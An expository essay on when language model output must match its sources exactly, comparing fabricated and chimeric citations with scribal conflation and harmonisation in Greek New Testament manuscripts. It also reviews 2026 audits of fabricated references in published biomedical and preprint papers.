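# Exact Reproduction and Recombination in Language Model Output

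## What must be reproduced exactly and what may be recombined

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a very large collection of documents. Most of its output is recombination, meaning new text made from parts or patterns of several sources. Recombination works well for explaining and summarising because a good explanation can be worded in many ways. But quotations, references and serial numbers all contain *exact spans*, which are stretches of output that are correct only if they match their source character for character, apart from stated formatting conventions.

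Ordinary answers mix the two. Suppose someone asks a model how the structure of DNA bears on heredity, and gets this reply:

> DNA has two chains coiled round one axis. Each base on one chain pairs with only one kind of base on the other, so the order of bases along either chain settles the order along its partner. The discoverers saw the point at once: "the specific pairing we have postulated immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism".
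>
> J. D. Watson and F. H. C. Crick, 1953, "Molecular Structure of Nucleic Acids: A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid", *Nature*, vol. 171, pp. 737–738, doi:10.1038/171737a0

The paper is real. *Nature* printed it on 25 April 1953, according to King's College London's *Publishing the findings*, and the details above agree with the publisher's own record for Watson and Crick (1953), *Molecular Structure of Nucleic Acids*. Span by span, the reply divides like this:

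| Span | Fixed | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The facts | Wording, order, length |
| Quotation | Every word, in sequence | Where it starts and stops; style of quotation marks |
| Authors | Who they are | Initials or full first names |
| Title | Its words | Capitals; colon or full stop before the subtitle |
| Journal, volume, pages, year | The name and the numbers | Order; "vol." and "pp." |
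| DOI | Every character after the label | Upper or lower case; the label itself |

Most of what may vary in a citation depends on the citation style. The US National Library of Medicine's entry for Watson and Crick's paper includes their full first names, an issue number and the day of publication. An online bibliography of medical history puts a full stop in the middle of the title and shortens the pages to 737-38. A reader can find the same two pages from either entry. A different year or a third author would be an error in every style.

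The last item, the DOI (digital object identifier), allows the least freedom. A DOI is a string that identifies one thing in a registry, and the International DOI Foundation's *Numbering* calls it an "opaque string" from which nobody should infer anything. Only a few variations are permitted. Under IANA's *Namespace Registration for Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* (2023), a program that compares two DOIs ignores the case of ordinary letters, removes the "doi:" label and any web address in front, and decodes the percent codes that web addresses need, so 10.1000/456#789 and 10.1000/456%23789 count as the same DOI. Replacing the final zero in the Watson and Crick DOI with the letter o would make it a different DOI. According to *DOI Basics*, the registration agency DataCite leaves i, l and o out of the DOIs it generates because people confuse them with 1 and 0.

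*Nature* also has a second record with the same authors and title, Watson and Crick (1974), at volume 248, page 765, with the DOI 10.1038/248765a0. Both DOIs give the volume and page, then "a0". This pattern has no official meaning, but anyone who has seen enough of these references could use it to build a convincing DOI for any page of the journal. The fields of a citation must all come from the same record. A citation that combines the volume from one record with the page and year from the other describes no publication, even though each field is genuine. Such a citation is a chimeric reference, or, in the words of a company founder quoted in Longreads, a "Frankenstein" citation.

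### Cases that convention decides

Translation replaces every word of a passage, and style guides disagree about whether the result is still a quotation. Royal Roads University explains that American Psychological Association (APA) style treats a writer's own translation as a paraphrase because it is "no longer a quotation of the original text". Seneca Polytechnic applies the same rule to translations by Google Translate or Microsoft Copilot. The Modern Language Association, in *when to use my trans*, keeps the quotation marks and adds "my trans." to the citation. Writers who translate a line of a Spanish poem themselves can choose the English wording, but they must reproduce a published translation exactly because its wording belongs to the translator.

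A writer may shorten a quotation if the reader can see that it has been shortened. Laramie County Community College teaches the usual marks, an ellipsis for missing words and brackets for added ones. The quoted words that remain must be exact. If the original has its own ellipses, The Chicago Manual of Style suggests putting the editor's ellipses in square brackets and explaining this in a note.

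Under the main style guides, modernising the spelling of a quotation is mostly acceptable if the change is acknowledged, and an error otherwise. CMOS Shop Talk's *Chicago Style Workout 13* (2017), from the Chicago manual's blog, allows certain changes to punctuation, capitals and spelling that help a quotation fit its surroundings. An earlier post, *Section 13.7 in the Spotlight* (2015), lets an editor restyle dashes but requires any change to spelling or emphasis to be acknowledged. In The Chicago Manual of Style's *Quotations and Dialogue*, the editors advise against changing "colour" to "color" inside quotations, though an editor who does so could add a note. APA style, according to Royal Roads University, permits a few silent changes, such as the case of the first letter, and requires notice of all others.

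Whether a number must be reproduced exactly depends on its use. The quantities 1.10 and 1.1 are equal, but software versions with those numbers are different releases. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models turn a comma-separated list of measurements into a Python list, which changes the layout but must preserve the digits. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models embed long decimals in a program and counted a number as missing if the model rounded it or rewrote it in scientific notation. That standard is right for a cryptographic constant but would be needlessly strict for the population of France.

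Reused code mixes parts that must be copied exactly with parts that can change. A programmer can rewrite the comments freely and can rename a variable, as long as the new name is used everywhere. An API key, the secret string that gives a program access to a service, must be copied exactly. Some copying mistakes stop the program, but Haque and colleagues point out that code with a missing or altered constant may run without any error and compute the wrong thing.

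In all these cases, something outside the text, such as a style guide, a registry, a compiler, or the purpose of the request, determines what must be reproduced exactly. Nothing in the characters "1.10" marks them as a version number, so the person or model writing the answer has to know that they are one.

### How a language model produces text

Models process text as *tokens*, which are often whole common words and otherwise fragments of words or numbers. A model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, might split the DOI above into pieces such as 171, 737, a and 0. Haque and colleagues note that this splitting lengthens numerical strings and makes small alterations easy.

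Language models work by *next-token prediction*. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. *Decoding* turns those probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different wordings. Either way, the new token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Standard decoding uses the same procedure for an explanation as for a DOI.

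*Pretraining* gives the model its knowledge. The model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and a training program adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average error. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result parametric memory, meaning facts encoded implicitly in the weights that the model can use without an outside database. *Post-training* then uses instructions, human preferences or rewards to turn this text predictor into an assistant. Haque and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that post-training may make exact reproduction less likely, because rewarding helpful, concise replies favours restructuring over long verbatim output.

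*Retrieval* means fetching documents or records from outside the model before or during generation, usually to add them to its input. Developers use it because a model's weights go out of date and hold rare facts poorly, as Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) explain in *To Copy or Not to Copy*.

### Recall from memory and copying from context

A model can therefore produce the Watson and Crick DOI in two ways. *Recall from memory* generates text from what the weights retain of the training data, without a source in the input. *Copying from context* reproduces text from the input. A correct DOI looks the same either way, but the two methods fail for different reasons.

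How accurately a model recalls a reference depends heavily on how famous the work is, and Watson and Crick's paper is about as easy to recall as any. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports an earlier finding that accuracy rises with the logarithm of how often other papers cite the work. In *GhostCite* (2026), models asked repeatedly for references kept returning celebrated papers such as "U-Net" in computer vision. The share of references to works that do not exist rose from about 28% for those dated 2000 to almost 99% for those dated 2025. When a model's weights hold little about a work, it still writes fluently and fills the gaps with likely details.

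The difficulty in copying is keeping one's place, and it has little to do with how famous the text is. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, frontier models of mid-2026, often failed to repeat a string given in the prompt, and did worse as the string grew longer or more repetitive. They conjecture that a model finds its place by searching the input for the last few tokens it has written and continuing from there, which goes wrong when those tokens occur in several places. The results in *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) fit this conjecture. Frontier models copied random strings accurately, but when Qwen3.5 was given 300 identical characters, it sometimes wrote too many, sometimes stopped short and sometimes returned nothing. Human typists can make a similar mistake. In one web transcription of Watson and Crick's paper, *A structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic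 Acid*, the words between two occurrences of "a single base from" are missing.

Retrieval lets a model copy information from its input instead of recalling it, which helps but does not guarantee exact reproduction. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a bibliographic database may still corrupt the data while processing the search results. When the input contradicts what the model remembers, phrasing can also determine which one it follows. Farahani and colleagues asked small models questions they knew the answer to, and put a false answer in the prompt. The models repeated the false answer when it appeared in an authoritative sentence opening with "According to records", but typically kept to the answer they remembered when the prompt mentioned the false one only vaguely.

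### Two opposite errors

A model can recombine text that it should reproduce exactly, as when it assembles a DOI from the journal's pattern. Manuscript copyists made a similar error, called conflation, when they joined two variant readings of a passage into one longer reading. A model can also copy verbatim when it should use fresh wording. Without its quotation marks, the sample answer would still be accurate word for word, but it would pass off Watson and Crick's sentence as the model's own explanation. The same fault occurs when a model assembles a summary from its source's sentences or presents a paragraph memorised from its training data as original.

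The two errors can occur within a few tokens of each other. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, as well as random key strings. Some outputs contained mistakes within the span. One changed "IPv" to "Ipv" in the middle of a key but got everything around it right. Other outputs continued past the end of the requested passage. In another case, a model asked to extract a whole laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence. A general push towards copying might have fixed that last failure, but it would have made the overruns worse. A fix has to get the start and end of the span right, as well as the characters between them.

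### Exact match and similarity

*Exact match* is the share of outputs identical to the target string. For n outputs ŷᵢ with targets yᵢ,

EM = (1/n) Σ 1[c(ŷᵢ) = c(yᵢ)]

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise, and c removes whatever differences a stated convention allows. For a DOI, c lowers the case and strips the label. For an API key, c does nothing.

Many evaluations use a similarity score instead, which gives partial credit. A common one starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string and subtracting from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. Applied to Watson and Crick's DOI and to the full sentence from which the sample answer quotes, it behaves badly:

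| Change | Similarity | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| "doi:" added in front of the DOI | 0.80 | 1 |
| One wrong digit in the DOI | 0.94 | 0 |
| "that" added before "we have postulated" | 0.97 | 0 |
| "not" dropped from "It has not escaped our notice" | 0.97 | 0 |

The harmless label gets the lowest score, and the change that reverses the sentence's meaning gets one of the highest. The added "that" is a real misquotation from the entry for *Molecular Structure of Nucleic Acids* in the library catalogue WorldCat. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) gives an arithmetic example in which writing "81" for "18" leaves character similarity at about 0.93.

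Scores based on embeddings, numerical representations of meaning, do not solve the problem. According to *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), they can penalise a reversed negation or dropped content too lightly. *FLAWS* (2025) fairly criticises character-level measures for the opposite fault, penalising differences in punctuation and formatting that do not matter. Exact match has this fault in an extreme form whenever c is badly chosen, so the conventions need to be settled before counting begins.

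A high average accuracy can hide frequent failures. In the test by Haque and colleagues, Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, reproduced 99.67% of the values in lists of 100 numbers but omitted at least one value in about a third of its runs. Longer spans are more likely to contain an error. If each token has an independent chance ε of being wrong, a span of T tokens is reproduced without error with probability (1 − ε)^T. At one error per thousand tokens, an eight-token DOI is correct more than 99% of the time and a thousand-token contract clause about 37%. The formula is only a rough guide because real errors are not independent. Zhang and colleagues found them concentrated at points where the correct token is only slightly more or less likely than its closest alternative.

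## How copyists of manuscripts blended their sources

Before printing, scribes copied books by hand, and any copy could become the source of further copies. Textual critics compare the surviving copies of a work to work out what its author wrote. They call the manuscript a scribe copies from the *exemplar*, and a manuscript's wording at a given place a *reading*. Much of what they know about scribes' mistakes comes from the Greek New Testament, which survives in thousands of copies.

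### From the exemplar to the copy and back

FromThePage, a platform for transcribing historical documents, quotes an analysis that divides copying into four eye movements. The copyist reads a little of the exemplar, looks across to the copy, writes, and looks back to the exemplar. After looking away, the copyist has only memory to rely on for the words and their place in the exemplar.

Early Greek manuscripts ran capital letters together without spaces, so a scribe could mistake one letter for another or divide the words wrongly. The scribe then had to remember each phrase long enough to write it down, and could keep the meaning but change the words. He might substitute a synonym, or the ending of a similar sentence he knew by heart. While writing, scribes spelled by ear and sometimes wrote a repeated syllable only once.

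When looking back at the source, the scribe searches for the words just written. If those words, or even just their last few letters, occur twice close together, the scribe's eye may land on the wrong occurrence. The scribe then skips the text in between if the eye lands too far ahead, or copies it again if the eye lands too far back. Critics call this source of error *homoeoteleuton*, from the Greek for "same ending". The gap in the web transcription of Watson and Crick's paper probably arose this way.

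Most blending of sources happened in a copyist's memory or because the copyist chose to keep two readings. A phrase altered in memory usually reads well, sometimes better than the original, whereas skipped words often leave a broken sentence that a later reader may notice.

### Conflation, harmonisation and contamination

Two standard examples show how conflation joins variant readings:

| Passage | One reading | Another reading | Combined reading |
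|---|---|---|---|
| Luke 24:53 | "blessing God" | "praising God" | "praising and blessing God" |
| Acts 20:28 | "the church of God" | "the church of the Lord" | "the church of the Lord and God" |

A scribe whose two source manuscripts disagreed could copy both phrases instead of choosing between them. The combined sentence is grammatical and keeps the wording of both sources. But if the author wrote only one of the two phrases, nobody had written the combined sentence before the scribe did.

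*Harmonisation* changes the wording of one passage to match a parallel passage. Scribes had many opportunities to do this in Matthew, Mark and Luke, which tell many of the same stories in different words. The Lord's Prayer opens with "Our Father in heaven" in Matthew and "Father" in Luke, but many manuscripts of Luke have Matthew's opening. A scribe who regularly said the prayer could make this change from memory, without a second manuscript. In *Scribal Harmonization in Greek Manuscripts of the Synoptic Gospels*, Pardee (2016) uses the term "cognitive exemplar" for the version of a story that a scribe remembered from hearing, reading and copying it. This version competed with the physical exemplar the scribe was copying. Pardee concludes that most of these changes were automatic.

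*Contamination* means that one manuscript contains readings from several exemplars. A scribe might follow one manuscript for the opening chapters and another for the rest, or might copy one and then correct the copy against the other. Each reading may come from an earlier manuscript, although no earlier manuscript had them all. A chimeric reference has the same structure. A true conflation of two citations would instead give both years or both author lists.

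Contamination defeats the usual way of working out which manuscript descends from which. Critics group manuscripts by shared errors, because two copies with the same unlikely mistake probably inherited it from a common ancestor. If manuscripts A and B share an error in one chapter, while B and C share a different error in the next, no simple family tree explains both. The classicist Paul Maas wrote that there was "no remedy" for contamination.

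A scribe's second exemplar could also be one he had read years before. Around 383 Jerome revised the Latin Gospels, partly to remove clauses that had made parallel passages artificially alike. In 1882 the Cambridge scholars Westcott and Hort wrote in *The New Testament in the Original Greek* that scribes used to the older Latin wording brought it back "by unwitting reminiscence" while copying Jerome's version, and gradually undid an appreciable part of his work.

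Copyists also tended to replace rare words with familiar ones. In some manuscripts of Mark 6:20, King Herod is "perplexed" (*ēporei*) after listening to John the Baptist. Most manuscripts have *epoiei* ("did"), a much more common verb with nearly the same letters, so that Herod "did many things". Most modern editors print the rarer verb.

### Why editors prefer the harder reading

When two readings survive, an editor asks which one a scribe was more likely to have changed into the other. Scribes could easily replace a strange word with an ordinary one, through inattention or because they thought the exemplar was wrong, but they had little reason to do the reverse. Editors therefore follow the rule *lectio difficilior potior*, "the harder reading is the stronger". Erasmus reasoned this way in the early 1500s, and Johann Albrecht Bengel gave the rule a Latin formula in 1725.

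Westcott and Hort separate two questions that the rule brings together. *Intrinsic probability* concerns what the author is likely to have written, and *transcriptional probability* concerns what a scribe is likely to have made of it. In modern notation, for a hard reading h and an easy reading e, the odds that h is original are roughly

P(h original) / P(e original) = [P(author writes h) / P(author writes e)] × [P(scribe turns h into e) / P(scribe turns e into h)]

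The first ratio usually favours the easy reading and the second the hard one. The rule relies on the second ratio generally outweighing the first. If the author was five times as likely to write the easy word as the hard one, but scribes changed the hard word to the easy one twenty times as often as the reverse, the odds are four to one in favour of the hard word.

The formula also explains the rule's limits. If the hard reading is nonsense, the first ratio is close to zero, and the second is unlikely to be large enough to offset it. Martin West, another classicist, warned that a harder reading must still be plausible. Critics also make an exception when a mechanical slip, such as a skipped line, would explain the difficulty, because the scribe then had no easy or hard word in mind.

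Westcott and Hort say that a scribe's correction normally shows "apparent superiority and latent inferiority." The scribe judged a single sentence quickly, and the change looks like an improvement until an editor studies the passage closely. Smooth wording is therefore poor evidence that a copy is accurate, and at a disputed point it can even be evidence against its accuracy.

### The dispute over the shorter reading

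Under an old companion rule, critics prefer the shorter reading because they assume that scribes added more than they left out. The assumption seemed reasonable, since conflation always lengthens a text and harmonisation often does. Critics began to doubt it when they counted scribes' additions and omissions.

Royse (2010), in *Scribal Habits in Early Greek New Testament Papyri*, examined the six most extensive early manuscripts of the New Testament, known as P45, P46, P47, P66, P72 and P75. He looked at *singular readings*, which occur in only one known manuscript and so are probably the work of that manuscript's own scribe. Wilson (2011), in *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, then applied the method to 33 chapters and to manuscripts of all periods. Both found more omissions than additions:

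| Count of singular readings | Omissions | Additions | Share that were omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royse, six early papyri (1981 figures) | 337 | 130 | 72% |
| Wilson, 33 chapters | 1,712 | 1,088 | 61% |

In Wilson's count, omissions were the majority in every book or group of books, from 57% in Mark to 68% in Luke. Later scribes omitted text less often than early ones, but they also omitted it more often than they added it.

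Defenders of the old rule reply that Royse attacked a cruder version than editors use. Johann Jakob Griesbach, who gave the rule its classic form, had already made exceptions for small omissions and for homoeoteleuton. Wilson reports Dirk Jongkind's argument that most of the omissions Royse found fall under those exceptions. That is a fair defence of Griesbach, but it means the rule applies to far fewer cases.

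Barbara Aland made a different objection, that singular readings are only a small part of what a papyrus contains. She instead compared whole papyri with a standard modern edition. Wilson answers that the editors of that edition preferred shorter readings, so comparing papyri with it cannot fairly show whether scribes added or omitted text. His answer is convincing, but singular readings are biased too, because they exclude any mistake that later scribes copied, and those may well have been the more plausible mistakes.

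The result also depends on whether one counts words or occasions. *Scribal habits in Codex Sinaiticus, Vaticanus, Ephraemi, Bezae, and Washingtonianus*, a study of five major manuscripts of Matthew, found that the singular readings of Vaticanus and Ephraemi add more words than they omit. Wilson counted occasions, and a scribe who often omits single words can still lengthen the text if his additions are longer.

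The best evidence comes from the rare cases in which an exemplar and its copy both survive, which Farnes researched (*Dissertation Spotlight*, 2018). Codex Claromontanus, a manuscript of Paul's letters in Greek and Latin, has two surviving direct copies from the ninth and tenth centuries. Logos' *A Fresh Approach to New Testament Scribal Habits* reports that when all three were compared in test passages, the two copyists had neither added nor omitted a word, but had made many substitutions and spelling errors and written some nonsense. Two scribes are too few to overturn the larger counts.

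### Hort's eight readings

The most famous argument from conflation concerns the age of a family of manuscripts. Critics sort New Testament manuscripts into *text types* according to the readings they share. The largest by far is the Byzantine, which Hort called "Syrian". Two smaller types are the Alexandrian, which includes what Hort called the "neutral" text, and the Western. The early printed editions followed the Byzantine type closely, so its age mattered a great deal.

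Hort chose eight places: Mark 6:33, 8:26, 9:38 and 9:49, and Luke 9:10, 11:54, 12:18 and 24:53. In each, he found one reading in the Alexandrian manuscripts, another in the Western, and a Byzantine reading that looked like a combination of the two. Westcott and Hort reported no Alexandrian or Western reading that looked like a combination of the other two types. They inferred that whoever produced the Byzantine text had worked from manuscripts of both other types, presumably throughout, and that the Byzantine text was therefore later than both. They dated its first stage to between 250 and 350, and suggested that its makers were trying to settle a conflict between texts that all had some claim to respect.

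Eight places in two Gospels are a small sample for dating the text of the whole New Testament, but Hort had two other arguments that do not depend on them. He said that Christian writers before about 250 often quoted Western and Alexandrian readings but never distinctively Byzantine ones. He also argued that where the Byzantine text has a reading of its own, that reading usually looks like a modification of another.

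A more serious objection is that two omissions can produce the same pattern as one conflation. *Conflation or Confusion?*, an appendix that defends the Byzantine text, proposes that Luke wrote "praising and blessing" and that a scribe accidentally dropped "and blessing", which left the Western reading. The Greek words, *ainountes* and *eulogountes*, both end in *-ountes*, so a scribe who had just written the first could look back to the end of the second and continue from there. The appendix also says that, by Hort's own reckoning, Codex Bezae, the chief Western manuscript, lacks 329 genuine words from the last three chapters of Luke. The Alexandrian reading would need a separate cause, and the appendix suggests that an editor shortened the phrase for style.

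Hort's explanation also requires two events, since someone had to change "blessing" to "praising" before anyone could join them. The counts by Royse and Wilson make the omissions easier to believe than they were in 1882. But the omissions must have left a different one of the two words in each group, and Hort found that arrangement eight times. The significance of those eight cases depends on how many places he searched, because he would not have noticed places where both groups lost the same word.

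Scribes of the other text types appear to have conflated readings too. *Conflation or Confusion?* lists 49 fairly clear candidates, and in 35 of them the Byzantine text may have supplied one of the readings that were combined, rather than the combined result. Fourteen of the longer readings come from Codex Vaticanus or Codex Sinaiticus (the two oldest great Bibles), seven from the Western text and eight from the Alexandrian. The study of five manuscripts of Matthew independently found conflated readings in Sinaiticus and Washingtonianus.

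The cases from Vaticanus and Sinaiticus do little to weaken Hort's argument, because he already knew that the scribes of single manuscripts conflated and gave examples before turning to groups. The Western and Alexandrian cases weaken it more, because they suggest that whole groups could acquire conflate readings. Six of the Byzantine readings on the list also have support from early papyri, which Hort did not have, so those readings are older than the revision he had in mind, whether or not they are conflate.

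The appendix applies a double standard. It readily accepts longer readings in other manuscripts as conflations but argues that every longer Byzantine reading is original. Without that preference, its list supports the more modest conclusion that conflation was widespread, and that a conflate reading can be evidence about one sentence without settling the age of a whole text. An early reading can survive in a late collection. Some later scholars describe the Byzantine text as the outcome of a long process, which fits this mixed evidence better than a single revision does.

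### How strongly remembered parallels pulled

Harmonisation leaves clearer traces than conflation, because the parallel passage usually survives. In a 2019 book, Pardee catalogued harmonising variants in Greek manuscripts of Matthew, Mark and Luke from the second to the fourth centuries. He analysed 94 variants in the papyrus P45 and judged that a parallel in another Gospel had likely influenced 31 of them and very likely influenced another 15.

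Copyists most often replaced the wording of the other Gospels with that of Matthew, which early Christians read and quoted more than Mark or Luke. Matthew was the only possible source for 41% of the harmonising variants across the manuscripts, and may have been the source for as many as 62%. Luke was the clear source for 15.7% and Mark for 12.1%.

The effect looks smaller in other counts. The study of five manuscripts of Matthew found that nearby text prompted changes in all five, but parallels in other Gospels seldom did. Ernest Colwell, whose work Royse extended, had also found that scribes harmonised to the immediate context much more often than to distant passages. Scribes were evidently influenced more by what they had just copied than by what they had learned years before.

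Wilson compared the singular readings that brought a passage closer to related wording with those that moved it further away. He counted 204 of the first kind and 411 of the second, or 301 without the 110 that came from skipping or accidental repetition. Memory may still have had an effect. A random slip can depart from a parallel in many ways and agree with it in very few, so 204 agreements may be far more than chance would produce. But the figures show that harmonisation was one cause of error among several, and agreement between two passages is not enough to establish it.

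### Copying experiments with a known line of descent

The original is lost for nearly all this evidence, so critics infer both what the scribe saw and what the scribe changed. Researchers have therefore made *artificial traditions*, sets of copies whose history they know. The University of Helsinki's *Tradition, artificial* explains that the copyists may work in a familiar language other than their mother tongue, to imitate a medieval scribe writing Latin. Copying by hand is slow, and by 2015 the largest handmade tradition had only slightly more than a hundred copies.

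Teemu Roos, a computer scientist, and Tuomas Heikkilä, a historian, ran one such experiment with two colleagues. The organisers and 17 volunteers copied an old Finnish poem about the death of Bishop Henry by hand. According to the University of Helsinki, the organisers then withheld some of the copies, to mimic losses from fire and neglect, and asked other researchers to reconstruct who had copied from whom. A copy could have more than one source, which allowed for contamination.

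One of their scores measures how well the reconstruction agrees with the true history about which of two copies is closer to a third. A second measures how well they agree about which of two copies is closer to the original. A reconstruction with no connections between copies gets slightly more than 50% on the first score, so 50% is roughly the floor. A standard tree-building program borrowed from biology got 67.9% on the first score and 58.5% on the second.

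The program scored low on direction partly because it is not designed to determine which copy came first. But Hort's argument was about direction. Manuscripts can be plainly related even when it is unclear whether the long reading came from the short ones or the reverse. The experiment tested methods for reconstructing family trees, and its scores do not measure how often the volunteers blended readings.

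### Safeguards

The Masoretes, Jewish scholars who worked from roughly the seventh to the tenth century, protected the text of the Hebrew Bible by recording how many verses, words and letters it contained. Their note for Genesis gives 1,534 verses, so if a scribe skipped one, the total would be wrong.

A count can show that text is missing, but not where it was or what it said. It also can't detect errors that leave the total unchanged. A word count would not have detected any of the substitutions in the two copies of Claromontanus, and a letter count would not have detected those where the wrong word was as long as the right one.

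The Masoretes also used marginal notes to keep scribes from replacing unusual forms. They wrote how many times such a form occurs in the Bible beside it, with a single small letter meaning that it occurs nowhere else. This warned the next scribe that the odd spelling was intentional. The harder-reading rule, by contrast, helps an editor recover a rare word after scribes have replaced it.

Scribes and their colleagues also corrected finished copies against an exemplar. Using the same exemplar catches copying slips, while using a second one can also catch errors in the first but brings in readings from another line of descent. The corrector of P66, a papyrus of John's Gospel from about the year 200, sometimes changed Byzantine readings to Alexandrian ones and sometimes did the reverse. *Conflation or Confusion?* takes this as a sign that the workshop had exemplars of both kinds. If so, the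 corrections gave the papyrus a more mixed text, whether or not they made it more accurate.

The safest way for a copyist to preserve two readings was to keep them separate. Where the Masoretes' tradition had one word in the written text and another for reading aloud, they left the written consonants unchanged and put the spoken word in the margin, so readers had both and could tell them apart. This depended on later scribes understanding what the margin was for. The Trinitarian sentence in the First Letter of John known as the Johannine Comma seems to have circulated as a marginal comment before scribes copied it into the text.

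### Logion and the harder reading

Editors of Greek texts now have software that rates readings by their probability. Logion, a neural network built at Princeton, learned to predict hidden words in premodern Greek from the words on either side. To look for scribal errors, it compares the word in the manuscripts with similarly spelled words that would fit the same place. If the manuscripts' word is very improbable and a similar one is very probable, the program suggests the similar word to a scholar. Its developers used it to find previously unnoticed errors in the works of Michael Psellos, an eleventh-century Byzantine writer.

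Logion picks the word that fits best, while the harder-reading rule calls for the one that fits less well, but they mostly apply to different situations. Editors use the rule to choose between two surviving readings that both make sense. Logion is most useful when every manuscript has the same suspicious word and the editor has to guess what stood there before, which textual critics call conjectural emendation.

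In the formula above, Logion estimates intrinsic probability and uses similar spelling as a rough guide to what a scribe might have confused. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it doesn't reflect that scribes turned rare words into common ones much more often than the reverse. An unusual word the author chose deliberately can therefore get the same low probability as a scribe's error, and a program that corrected both automatically would repeat the scribes' mistake of replacing rare words. Logion leaves the decision to an editor, who can consider how the error would have arisen.

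### From scribes to language models

Language models share several of the scribes' difficulties. Wen and colleagues conjecture that models search for recent tokens, which would resemble a copyist looking back to the exemplar and would fail in the same way when words repeat. The models in *GhostCite* that kept returning celebrated papers resemble the scribes who filled Mark and Luke with the wording of Matthew. In both cases the familiar version displaced the less familiar one. In models, this tendency towards probable strings comes from how they learn.

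The comparison is weakest when a model recalls text from memory. A scribe who was unsure of a word could check the exemplar again, and so could a corrector years later. A model writing a DOI from its weights alone has no source to check. It is more like a scribe writing out a Gospel by heart while remembering several versions of each story. Copying from context is closer to ordinary scribal work, but having the correct text available may not prevent blending, since scribes made many of their blends with the correct text open in front of them.

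Scribal conflation also differs from a chimeric reference in that it was sometimes deliberate. Some scribes had two respectable readings and combined them to avoid losing either, and a reader who knew the variants could separate them again. A chimeric reference omits part of each record it combines, and nothing on the page shows that there were two.

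## Blended citations and quotations in published papers and court filings

Citations are easier to check than manuscripts, because the only question is whether the cited paper exists, and databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex list most papers that do. In 2026, several groups used these databases to search circulating papers for fabricated references, meaning any citations to works that do not exist.

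### Two large audits that differ forty-fold

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post manuscripts before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles.

The team checked each cited title with a program that searched an index built from two scholarly databases and accepted any record with a sufficiently similar title. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, and a second attempt at reading the titles cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar.

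Many of the references that remained were real works that the databases did not list or whose titles the program had misread. These failures had occurred at a fairly steady rate until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier rate as a baseline. In outline,

estimated fabricated share at time t = u(t) − u₀

where u(t) is the unmatched share of references at that time and u₀ is the unmatched share before language models were in wide use. For August 2025 they estimated:

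| Collection | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the total for 2025 is 146,932. Almost two-thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample of recent papers.

Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound, and it probably is for chimeric references, because a title search cannot detect a real title with the wrong authors, volume or year. The Google Scholar step also accepted a title if several papers cited it, even if the search never found the work. But the subtraction depends on ordinary matching failures staying as common as before. If researchers began citing more blog posts and other web documents after 2022, and the language model failed to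 remove them all, some of the excess references are real sources.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the other large audit, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. It covered 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, the audit checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. The team counted a reference as fabricated if no database contained it, and found 4,046 in 2,810 papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the system's precision as 91%, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven may be real.

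In the audit, about 11 in every 10,000 papers over the whole period contained at least one fabricated reference. Affected papers had 1.44 each on average, which makes about 16 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of affected papers for three periods. The last column below is each share multiplied by the overall average of 1.44, so it is approximate.

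| Period | Affected papers | Affected per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 5 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 22 | about 31 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36 | about 52 |

Papers with fake citations became about ten times as common. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports an increase of more than 12-fold, which probably refers to the number of fake citations. That number would have grown faster than the share of affected papers if those papers also came to contain more fake citations each.

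The two audits give very different figures for PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% comes to nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, more than forty times the *Lancet* figure for 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team checked. PubMed gives identifiers only to works it lists, so a fabricated reference will usually lack one and fall into the 23% that Topaz's team excluded. The team could find only fabricated references whose identifier was invented or belonged to another paper, so its count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers, but their figure is a statistical excess and can't be used to identify which references are false.

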